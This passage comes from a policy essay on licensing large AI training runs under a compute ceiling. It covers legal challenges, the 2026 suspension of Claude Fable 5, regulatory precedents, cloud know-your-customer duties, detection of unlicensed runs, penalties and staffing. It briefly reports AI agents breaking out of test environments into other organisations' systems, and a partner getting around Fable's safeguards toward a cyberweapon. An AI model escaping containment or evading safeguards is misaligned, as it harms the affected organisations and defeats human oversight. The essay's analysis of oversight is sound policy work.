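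The government would have a harder case if its rules depended on a model's words. An agency that refused licences because a model might give instructions for a biological weapon could face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Governments seldom pass this test, but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court let Congress forbid people to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful methods of resolving conflict, without proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think a court could treat the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons similarly, but that some courts might find loss of control too abstract. They wrote in 2025, before AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Those incidents make loss of control less abstract, although they did far less damage than a ceiling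 is meant to prevent.

If a court decided that training was speech and that the licensing scheme was not content-neutral, the agency would have to apply clear standards, decide promptly, allow judicial review and justify each refusal itself. Having to justify refusals would remove one of the main attractions of a licence, which is that the applicant bears the burden of proof. It would also be hard to write clear standards into a public-interest statute.

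A ceiling is a very clear standard, but Mark and Scher warn that outright bans on development come close to a classic prior restraint on speech. The government can justify such a restraint only by showing that the speech would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and it could hardly show this for a model that nobody has trained. The ceiling statute therefore depends heavily on a court agreeing that a limit on computation isn't a limit on speech, or is at most a content-neutral one. A court seems more likely than not to agree, and Mark and Scher expect well-designed approval regulation to survive. But they also consider such regulation sound policy, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech.

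### An agency whose head the president can dismiss

Several proposals would give licensing to an independent body, in the hope that it would resist political pressure to approve popular projects. The Supreme Court made such independence much harder to arrange on 29 June 2026, when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of such commissions from such dismissals.

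According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. It held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions "against private parties", for example by making binding regulations or deciding cases. An agency that refused training licences would plainly be exercising executive power. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack.

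Even if Congress called a licensing commission independent, the president could probably fire its members at will. Smith's choice between the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and a new commission therefore matters less for protection from the White House than it did when he wrote. Some people will welcome this because a president, unlike a commissioner, answers to voters for decisions about the future of AI. But a cap would be harder to enforce, because the president would also face the political backlash from refusing a large American company and may come under intense pressure to let it proceed.

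How far a president could act on that pressure depends on the statute. Under a public-interest statute, the president could replace the commissioners with people who believe rapid progress is in the public interest, and their approvals would probably be lawful. Under a ceiling statute, no commissioner could lawfully approve the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a competitor whose own large run had been refused might be able to challenge an approval in court. The president could instead tell officials to ignore violations. Courts rarely order an agency to enforce the law against a violator, so a ceiling would still depend on the president's willingness to enforce it.

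Congress still has tools such as quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting when too few members are present, and supermajority rules, which would usually require a vote from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service mentions both and warns that such rules can prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. But if a run is illegal without a licence, it stays illegal while the agency can't act. Congress could require four votes out of five seats for an approval and count empty seats as votes against. A president who dismissed the dissenters would gain nothing until the Senate confirmed their replacements. The rule could also block harmless runs below the ceiling, perhaps for years.

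### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a frontier model off the market without a licensing statute. On 12 June the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

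The Commerce Department relied on export law. It can impose a licence requirement on a company privately and immediately by sending an "is-informed" letter. Just Security reports that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter to Anthropic cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. But the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not identify any military-intelligence use.

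The legal basis was also doubtful because export rules cover the release of technology to a foreigner, and Fable's users receive answers, not the model's weights or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best argument is that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations don't treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on 23 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable on 1 July.

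Export law would be a poor basis for a ceiling. A company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing, so the department would have no obvious ground for refusing the run. It might be able to keep foreign employees away from the weights, which could badly disrupt training at companies that depend on those employees. But Rozenshtein points out that this could also exclude the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

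The dispute also showed that without a published standard, nobody can say how serious a weakness must be to justify withholding permission. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government intends to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a procedure.

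Critics with quite different politics have complained about the review process that followed. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that an unpublished framework for frontier models, reportedly completed in August, is voluntary in name only. The libertarian Cato Institute objects that nobody knows what made the withheld models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. A numerical ceiling would at least provide a known standard for allowing or refusing training runs, even if many people disliked the number.

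### How existing regulators refuse

The agencies that supporters of AI licensing cite as examples rarely refuse an application formally, partly because applicants seldom ask for something they know they can't have, and partly because regulators have quieter ways to stop a project.

The closest available figures to a refusal rate come from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) published decisions on new drugs. Sacks and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, examined 302 applications for new drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half of them at the first attempt and almost three-quarters in the end. Companies often succeeded later by supplying more evidence or correcting a fault. An AI company proposing a run above the ceiling could not do the same, since the only correction that could help is a smaller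 run. The approval rate also excludes drugs that companies abandon during trials, where most candidates fail.

The history of drug regulation shows why a licensing law must specify what happens when the agency doesn't answer an application. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 statute gave the FDA only 60 days to block an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell its drug if the FDA missed the deadline. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative that later proved to cause severe birth defects. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, and the company eventually withdrew it, so her persistence kept the drug off the American market without a formal denial. If a licensing statute let a training run proceed whenever the agency missed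 its deadline, a capability cap would depend on officials being as persistent as Kelsey.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has formally denied very few reactor applications. In January 2022 it denied one from Oklo, which had applied in 2020 to build a small reactor in Idaho. The commission said Oklo had not given it enough information about possible accidents and the classification of safety systems. It did not find the design unsafe, and it left the company free to apply again. An agency can refuse a careless applicant for missing information, but not the well-prepared company with the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

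A more useful precedent is the proposed reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Act prohibited reactor licences for foreign-owned companies, and the French utility EDF owned all of the applicant. In 2012 a licensing board at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ruled the company ineligible. The board did not have to decide whether the reactor would be safe or useful, and an agency enforcing a statutory ceiling would not have to decide that about a model either. Congress relaxed the ownership rule for many allied countries in 2024, which shows that lawmakers can later loosen even a firm statutory prohibition.

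Most nuclear projects that stop were never denied a licence. Between 2007 and 2009, companies applied to build 28 reactors in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually licensed 14 of them, and the applicants withdrew or suspended the rest. Only two of the 14, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have started operating. The cost of preparing an application can itself be a serious obstacle. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million on the application for its first design. The largest AI companies could afford that, so application costs alone would not reliably cap capability.

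People still disagree about whether licensing caused the long decline in reactor building. Those who blame it point out that new safety requirements in the 1970s, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, forced builders to redesign plants already under construction, and that delays were very expensive when interest rates were high. Others blame the economics of electricity, since demand grew more slowly after 1973 than expected and utilities had begun cancelling orders well before the accident.

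*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled by 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. But regulation can also increase the need for supervision, so these figures don't fully separate its effect from other causes. The later record is a little clearer, because companies never began or never finished 12 reactors that had licences. Licensing probably made nuclear power more expensive, but it did not by itself stop construction, and it was never designed to hold the number of reactors at a fixed level.

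Although China calls its system for generative AI registration, it works more like a release licence. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before they can lawfully offer the public a service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported 302 registered services by the end of 2024, but it doesn't publish the number it turned down, so nobody outside the government can calculate a refusal rate. The process mainly concerns a service's content and data, and doesn't limit the size of the models a company may train. The rules exempt research and internal use.

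### Where the comparison with medicines fails

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) attribute the effectiveness of drug regulation to how companies respond to a regulator that requires tests and can veto a drug based on the results. Companies run more tests because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than they would want for themselves. A company with other drugs in development also has good reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, since the company's future profits depend on later approvals.

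This arrangement depends on conditions that medicine largely provides. A drug is a particular molecule, so doctors can pool evidence from thousands of patients who took it. Toxicologists know many of the ways a drug can cause harm, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each will happen. Companies would find it hard to hide a clinical trial. They would also find it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely, partly because insurers wouldn't cover the drug.

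Frontier AI meets few of these conditions so far. Developers and users can alter a model through further training or by connecting it to other software, and it is unclear when the result becomes a new product that needs its own approval. Evidence about one version may not apply to the next. No one can yet assign reliable probabilities to the worst outcomes, and there may be some that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests of AI models with the stress tests that financial institutions underwent before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

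A failed drug does little harm if it stays in the laboratory, but a thief can copy and use an AI model that its developer never released. Carpenter and Ezell say this raises the question of whether large training runs should need approval. They don't rule out approval regulation for AI, and they expect better tests and experience with milder rules to help. They also show that the FDA struggles to enforce conditions once a product is on sale. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008.

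A compute ceiling lets the agency refuse a run without predicting what the model would do. However, it also weakens an incentive that Carpenter and Ezell consider central to approval regulation. Companies would have less reason to do extra testing, because no amount of it would win permission for a run above the ceiling. A law could preserve some of that incentive by requiring a conditional licence for smaller runs, as in the combination of trigger threshold and ceiling described earlier.

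The product would still be hard to define. The company could withdraw its application, train separate models for science, programming and planning at 10^26 FLOP each, and then link them to work as a single system. The agency would have to decide whether this was three lawful runs or one unlawful run, and a judge would make the final decision unless Congress had settled the point in the statute.

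## Finding and stopping runs that have no licence

A company that expected a refusal might start training without applying, so a licensing agency would need other ways to find out about large runs. Frontier runs would be hard to hide at present, because each needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town. The agency would find it harder to detect runs by developers that own their data centres, since no supplier could report them, and the smaller runs that would become illegal as a ceiling came down.

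### Know-your-customer duties

Many developers rent chips from a compute provider such as Microsoft or Amazon. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes giving these providers duties similar to those of banks, which must check who their customers are and report suspicious ones.

The government would first set a threshold of total compute, initially roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. A cloud provider can tell when a customer is near the threshold without seeing the customer's data. It bills by the chip-hour and knows the speed of each chip, so it can calculate the most operations the customer could have performed.

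Before supplying compute above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of the customer's directors and ultimate owners, and check them against government registers. The customer would also outline what the compute was for. The provider would receive warnings when usage reached, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut it off.

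Unlicensed runs on rented chips should be rare, because large customers negotiate with cloud providers in advance. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Department of Commerce, note that customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate for them.

The provider would report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding or a request for far more compute than existing frontier models needed. The government could order a provider to suspend a customer, and could fine providers that deliberately ignored their duties.

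This scheme identifies customers but does not limit their usage. Egan and Heim say the same checks could enforce later rules, so a licensing law could require the provider to see a training licence before the run and compare the customer's usage with the authorised total. A customer using 100,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, as in the earlier example, would reach 80 per cent of a 10^26 FLOP ceiling after 23 days and the ceiling after 29. Six days is enough time to ask for a licence but probably not to investigate a doubtful answer, so the provider should check the licence before signing a contract.

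Customers' bills also overstate the size of a run. According to Egan and Heim, developers may use two to four times as much compute in total as the final training run takes, because they refine a model repeatedly. A provider that cut off every customer whose total usage reached the ceiling would therefore stop some lawful runs. To avoid this, the agency could require licensed developers to declare which usage belongs to which run.

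The scheme works less well when the provider and the developer have the same interests. Some providers have close partnerships with the developers they supply, as Microsoft has with OpenAI, and might not look hard for violations. A developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies keep records of their own use, though the government would probably need new legal authority to require it. Even then, inspectors would have to check the records, because a company that had decided to train illegally would be unlikely to report itself.

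### What became of the American rules

The 2023 executive order adopted part of this idea. It required developers to report their own large runs and the Department of Commerce to propose a reporting rule for cloud providers. The department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had 15 days to report any deal that could result in a foreign customer training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Each report would have estimated the number of operations in the training run and given its planned start and finish dates. Providers would have had to hold their foreign resellers to the same duties and suspend resellers that persistently failed to comply.

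The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security accepted comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024 (BIS 2024), but the rule was still a proposal in March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump had revoked the executive order on which the developers' reporting duty was based.

Neither the proposed rule nor S. 5616 would have done much to enforce a ceiling on American companies. Under the proposed rule, a provider's duties would have ended once it had verified that a customer and its owners were American. The know-your-customer standards in S. 5616 also apply only to dealings with foreigners.

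In November 2026 the department addressed the subject again, this time through export law. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold equals the full output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

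This rule doesn't restrict American developers either, but a domestic licensing law could borrow from it. It counts the combined compute of linked data centres, so splitting a job between them does not avoid the threshold. It also covers customers that train models for a restricted company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the chip supplier knew of a prohibited use. A similar presumption in a licensing law would give suppliers a strong reason to ask data centres about their customers.

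The bureau's authority over cloud computing is as doubtful here as it was in the Fable dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. Congress could avoid this dispute by writing authority over computing services into the licensing statute.

### Which data centres to supervise

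An agency could also supervise data centres. ControlAI proposes a compute licence, separate from its proposed training licence, for cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. Under S. 5616, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, the owner of a data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second would have to report only its location and the owner's name.

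The time a site takes to complete a run is the size of the run divided by the site's speed. The table shows this time for a site just below each threshold, with chips that perform 10^15 operations per second.

| | ControlAI | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre threshold, per second | 10^17 FLOP | 10^20 operations |
| Equivalent number of chips | 100 | 100,000 |
| Size of run that the proposal covers | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
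| Time to reach that size at full use | 3.2 years | 12 days |
| Time at 40 per cent utilisation | 7.9 years | 29 days |

The threshold for reporting data centres in S. 5616 is too high to reveal unlicensed runs. The owner of 99,000 chips could exceed the bill's compute threshold for models within about a month without ever having to report the data centre. ControlAI's threshold of 100 chips leaves a wide margin, but that many chips fit into about a dozen servers, so an agency using it would have to supervise universities and many ordinary businesses, few of which could train anything near the frontier.

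A better threshold would depend on the longest run that a developer is likely to attempt:

data-centre threshold = compute ceiling ÷ (utilisation × seconds in the longest run)

To reach a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP in one year at 40 per cent utilisation, a developer needs chips with a combined peak speed of 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 8,000 chips. If each chip uses 700 watts, as an H100 can, and the rest of the data centre uses as much again, the site needs about 11 megawatts. Egan and Heim cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, and only a minority of those contained AI chips. The number has presumably grown since, but one country's agency might have a few hundred sites to supervise, which seems manageable.

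Inspections would become harder to manage if the ceiling fell. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the matching data-centre threshold would be about 900 chips after two years. With a tenfold yearly gain, it would be 80, slightly below ControlAI's figure. The agency could inspect only the largest sites and register the rest, but it would then be more likely to miss a run at a small site or one split among several.

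### Signs of an undeclared run

Heim and Egan estimated that completing a training run of 10^26 operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100 chips and cost at least $350 million at 2023 cloud prices. They expected cloud providers to notice such a run because fewer than a dozen organisations trained at close to that scale.

The provider must also distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model. During training, many chips constantly exchange data, while little traffic leaves the cluster. A model that serves the public continually sends answers to many internet addresses, and demand often drops at night. Providers can observe these patterns without reading a customer's data.

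The two researchers called this early work, and changes in training have probably made the patterns less reliable. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation is a model producing answers, so inside the data centre it can look like ordinary use. But the answers don't go to outside customers, and that might reveal the run. A provider would do better to treat these patterns as a reason to ask questions than as proof.

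When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting theirs into smaller amounts, and Congress made this a crime. A developer might similarly try to stay under a licensing threshold by spreading its work over several providers or ordering compute through shell companies. Checking who ultimately owns each compute customer would help identify the shell companies.

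Heim and Egan suggest that providers look for workloads divided between them by comparing their near-threshold customers, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers they have in common. Competition law may restrict such exchanges, so the government might have to authorise them or collect the information itself. Heim and Egan also recommend six-monthly figures on how much compute customers in each region rent. An unexplained rise in smaller orders could be an early warning, although it wouldn't show who was responsible.

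For developers that own their data centres, the agency would have to rely more on physical evidence. Chip sales records show where large shipments went, but buyers can resell chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that advanced Nvidia chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom despite American export controls. Electricity use is harder to hide, since 48,000 H100s can draw about 34 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. Power use doesn't show what the chips are computing, but a site that uses much more power than its declared chips require deserves an inspection. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

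Employees may be the best source of information about unlicensed runs. Egan and Heim recommend paying people who report violations, as the United States does for people who report money laundering. A frontier run involves many engineers over several months, and a company hiding one would need all of them to keep quiet. The rewards would have to be large, because an engineer who exposes an unlicensed run may lose a well-paid job and their company shares may fall in value.

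### Stopping the run

Once the agency found an unlicensed run, it would order the developer to stop. If the developer rented its chips, the agency could also order the cloud provider to end the developer's access. Egan and Heim consider this a major advantage of cloud computing over chip sales. A provider can end access at any time, whereas chips can't easily be recovered once sold.

A developer with its own data centre could ignore an order to stop. The agency would then have to go to court, as S. 5616 would allow the Attorney General to do, and send inspectors to confirm that the chips had stopped. Chips that need a renewable licence to perform large runs would make enforcement easier, but no American law requires them.

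The developer will have saved checkpoints and could resume training from one elsewhere, so a cut-off order should also block the transfer of the developer's stored files until the agency decides whether to delete them. Because the agency may be unable to confirm that every copy is gone, it would do best to act before the model passes the capability ceiling.

A regulator that acts early will sometimes stop a lawful run. A mistaken pause delays the developer but loses little completed work, because training can resume from a checkpoint. Idle chips are still expensive, so the developer should get a prompt hearing.

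### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a company if breaking the law would leave the company worse off on average, given the chance that it isn't caught. Suppose an unlicensed run costs $500 million and takes 90 days, and the finished model would bring in $5 billion. At $1 million a day, the fine would be $90 million. If the company could pay the fine and keep using the model, the run would be very profitable even if the agency was certain to find it.

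Taking the model away makes much more difference. If the agency catches the company before the model earns anything, the company loses the cost of the run and all the expected revenue. The table shows how likely detection must be before the company would expect to lose money.

| Penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $90 million fine; company keeps the model | None is high enough |
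| Loss of the model | 90% |
| Loss of the model and a $90 million fine | 88% |
| Loss of the model and a $5 billion fine | 45% |

These figures leave out running costs and the profit the company could make from a lawful model, both of which would make breaking the law less attractive. They also leave out the value of getting ahead of competitors, which could make it much more attractive. But under almost any reasonable assumptions, $1 million a day adds very little to the threat of losing the model.

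Smaller fines can work when obeying the law is cheap. Egan and Heim recount that few banks complied with American bank-reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Then a single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting. Compute providers are in a similar position, because identifying a few very large customers costs them little. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have allowed fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. The maximum fine on a $350 million contract would be $700 million, so a provider with an even chance of detection could expect to lose at least as much as it gained.

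A developer that expects to gain billions of dollars needs a stronger deterrent than a fine. Prison may be one, since executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Under S. 5616, prison applies only to releasing a prohibited model, so the penalty would have to be extended to unlicensed training itself.

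## Whether the agency could hire enough qualified staff

Even with a clear statute and good ways of finding unlicensed runs, an agency needs people who can judge whether the claims in a developer's application are true. A full safety review of every frontier run would probably take more than a hundred specialists. The budget of the US government centre that does the most similar work would pay for fewer than thirty. An agency that only had to enforce a compute ceiling could manage with far fewer, which is one of the better arguments for a ceiling.

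### How many reviewers the work would take

Suppose developers apply for 30 licences a year, and each application occupies eight reviewers for six months. The agency then needs:

30 applications × 8 reviewers × 0.5 years = 120 full-time reviewers

Thirty applications is a reasonable guess. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that fewer than a dozen organisations trained at close to 10^26 FLOP, and each might do two or three large runs. Six months would cover about six weeks to study the application, a 90-day training run, and about six weeks to test the model.

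A team of eight might include two people who understand training methods well enough to check the company's compute figures and forecasts. Three would test the model's capabilities, one each for cyberattacks, biology and autonomous action. Two security specialists would inspect the data centres, and a lawyer would make sure the decision could withstand a court challenge. This is a small workforce by the standards of other regulators. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, according to *Certified Safe*.

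The estimate leaves out much of the work, though. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examine whether the US government could run the main proposed kinds of AI regulation. They point out that a licensing agency needs experts to write the criteria before it can judge any application, and more experts to watch for violations and revoke licences. Writing criteria is especially hard for general-purpose models because nobody knows all their uses when developers train them, whereas a car-safety agency can design crash tests to resemble real accidents.

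Guha and colleagues also doubt that the number of applications would stay small. By their count, the FDA approved 64 AI-enabled medical devices in 2018 and 221 in 2023. If applications to train frontier models grew at the same rate, 30 a year would become about 100 within five years, and the agency would need more than 400 reviewers. A high trigger threshold could keep the number of applications down, but the agency would then examine a smaller share of the models that might be dangerous.

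### What the government has now

The American body closest to a licensing agency is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is a division of the Commerce Department that evaluates new models but has no power to license anything. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

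IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that a technical employee at the centre costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $10 million would pay for 28 people if the centre bought no computing and hired no contractors. IFP puts the centre's actual funding for 2026 at about $15 million, because the centre also had a loan from a federal technology fund.

The 120 reviewers would cost $42 million a year on the same basis. Adding support staff, contracts and computing at IFP's ratios brings the total to between $60 million and $64 million, or about $2 million for each application. That is roughly six times CAISI's annual allocation, and the centre would still need money for its existing work. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, which does not include licensing AI training.

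The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which implies around $80 million a year for the British institute. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match the British share of total government spending. So Congress and successive administrations could afford a much larger centre but have kept it small.

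The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million for the centre. A bill by Representative Obernolte would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year, although he told a hearing in July 2026 that it needed closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would require.

More money would not immediately produce a functioning agency, and the centre's recent history is discouraging. The Associated Press reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been acting director since. Other employees have also left,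 and the centre has stopped publishing its research.

In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. But the centre may have only a few dozen employees, so losing three senior people from its daily work would be serious.

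### Pay, clearances and working conditions

NIST (2025) advertised a post evaluating AI models at the centre in December 2025, with a salary of between $120,579 and $195,200 a year. Two months later, a similar post offered up to $197,200, according to FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that people with the necessary skills could easily earn more in the private sector. IFP says the centre would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than the top of the ordinary federal pay scale to compete.

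A licensing agency would compete for the same people. NIST's recruitment notice *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* cites a "severe shortage of candidates" for such work. The phrase also appears in NIST's notices for cyber specialists, evaluators of biological models and researchers on the security of AI agents. Together these notices cover most of the technical skills in the team of eight. The phrase is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such a shortage is also the legal ground on which NIST can hire directly, without the usual ranking of applicants. But an agency that could easily fill these posts would have little need for that power.

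Higher pay would solve only part of the problem. *Certified Safe* reports that about 15 per cent of working Americans have government jobs, compared with 9 per cent of people with doctorates and about 5 per cent of those with doctorates in AI. When researchers asked AI specialists about their careers, government came last for opportunities to advance, colleagues and professional culture, and freedom to pursue research interests. Job security, a traditional advantage of government work, has also weakened. According to NIST's notice, a new employee may have to serve a trial year, after which the job ends unless someone certifies in writing that keeping the employee is in the public interest.

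Some reviewers would also need security clearances, especially those who inspect data centres or test whether models can help with weapons. Waiting for clearances can slow hiring considerably. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American infrastructure from hackers, lost staff to cuts in 2025 and has been trying to rebuild. In September 2026, it had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*), twice the number of reviewers in the example. A new licensing agency could have funding and recruits but still be unable to examine applications for months.

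*Certified Safe* is more hopeful, because only a few developers can afford frontier runs and so few reviews would be active at once. The agency would also learn from confidential results on earlier models, which no single developer could see, and it could hire academics for particular projects. If trusted developers supplied much of the testing, only the senior officials who made the decisions would need rare expertise. The last suggestion is the least convincing, because junior reviewers would need considerable skill to notice when a developer's tests were misleading.

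### What a shortage does to a ceiling

An agency with 60 reviewers instead of 120 could complete 15 full reviews a year. If it received 30 applications, the effect of the shortfall would depend on whether the law set a deadline.

Suppose the agency has half the staff it needs, and the law treats an application as approved if the agency has not answered within six months. Officials could examine half the applications properly and let the rest through, or spend half the necessary time on each. Either way, they would approve runs they had not properly checked. A developer could exploit this by submitting several applications at once, or by sending more documents than officials could read. Some approved runs might exceed the ceiling because a company had left part of its compute out of the declared total and no one had time to find it.

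Without a deadline, the queue of unexamined applications would grow by 15 a year. After two years, a new applicant would have 30 others ahead of it and would wait two years for its review to begin. A medical model with excellent safeguards would wait as long as a reckless project, unless the agency could tell them apart before reviewing them.

Guha and colleagues warn that very burdensome licensing could act as a partial ban, and a long queue for licences would have the same effect. Some supporters of a cap might welcome the delay, but a queue would limit the number of training runs, not their size. A company that could start only one run every few years would have good reason to make it as large as the law allowed. The limit would also end as soon as Congress gave the agency more staff or set a deadline for decisions.

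Congress would be under pressure to do both, as the history of drug approval suggests. Between 1986 and 1992, the FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review a new drug. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews, and by 2018 the median for a standard application had fallen to 10.1 months. Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that the agency may have saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. Patients gained earlier access to useful drugs, so the change may still have been worthwhile. With a model near a capability ceiling, however, weaker evidence would make the agency more likely to approve a training run that the law was meant to prevent.

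A statute that sets a ceiling on training runs can remove some of the danger of understaffing by providing that an unanswered application never counts as approval for a run above the ceiling. A staff shortage could then delay lawful runs but could not make an unlawful one legal. A conditional licence lacks this protection, because nobody knows whether an application meets the conditions until someone has examined it.

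### Why a compute ceiling needs fewer experts

To apply a compute ceiling, the agency only has to check the company's declared compute, which two engineers could probably do in a month. At that rate, 30 applications a year would take five full-time engineers.

The table compares this check with the full safety review, using the same assumptions for any number of applications.

| Applications a year | Reviewers for a full safety review | Engineers for a compute check |
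|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 2 |
| 30 | 120 | 5 |
| 100 | 400 | 17 |
| 300 | 1,200 | 50 |

The agency would also need inspectors to look for undeclared runs, whichever kind of licence it issued. If there were 300 large data centres and two inspectors spent a week at each one every year, the agency would need about 13 inspectors. An agency that only enforced a compute ceiling might therefore need about 20 technical staff, plus lawyers and managers. CAISSI's present budget might almost cover them.

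Schuett and colleagues favour starting with broad principles. They assume that regulators of frontier AI currently have limited expertise, and they urge governments to build it up quickly. Broad principles take the most expertise to apply, so an agency that started with them would need that expertise before it had built it up.

Even with a ceiling, the agency would need some experts. The engineers who check applications can treat the number as given, but someone has to choose it and lower it as algorithms improve. A mistake in reviewing an application affects one model, while a mistake in setting the ceiling could let through every dangerous run that fits under it or stop harmless work throughout the industry. The agency would therefore need a small group of excellent researchers to study how capability depends on compute, though hiring ten such people is far easier than hiring 120.

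Even with the best possible threshold, a compute check is less accurate than a competent review. It would block a large model designed only to forecast the weather and allow a smaller one that was unusually good at designing viruses. Guha and colleagues expect the second kind of error to become more common, since small models keep catching up with larger ones. A full review would catch some of these cases, but only if the reviewers had enough time and skill. An overworked agency might make as many mistakes as a simple rule and cost several times as much.

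A ceiling also saves fewer staff if runs below it need a conditional licence, because most of the 30 applications would still require a full review. But the agency could assign its best staff to the runs closest to the ceiling, and a poor review would do limited damage because no approved run could be very large.

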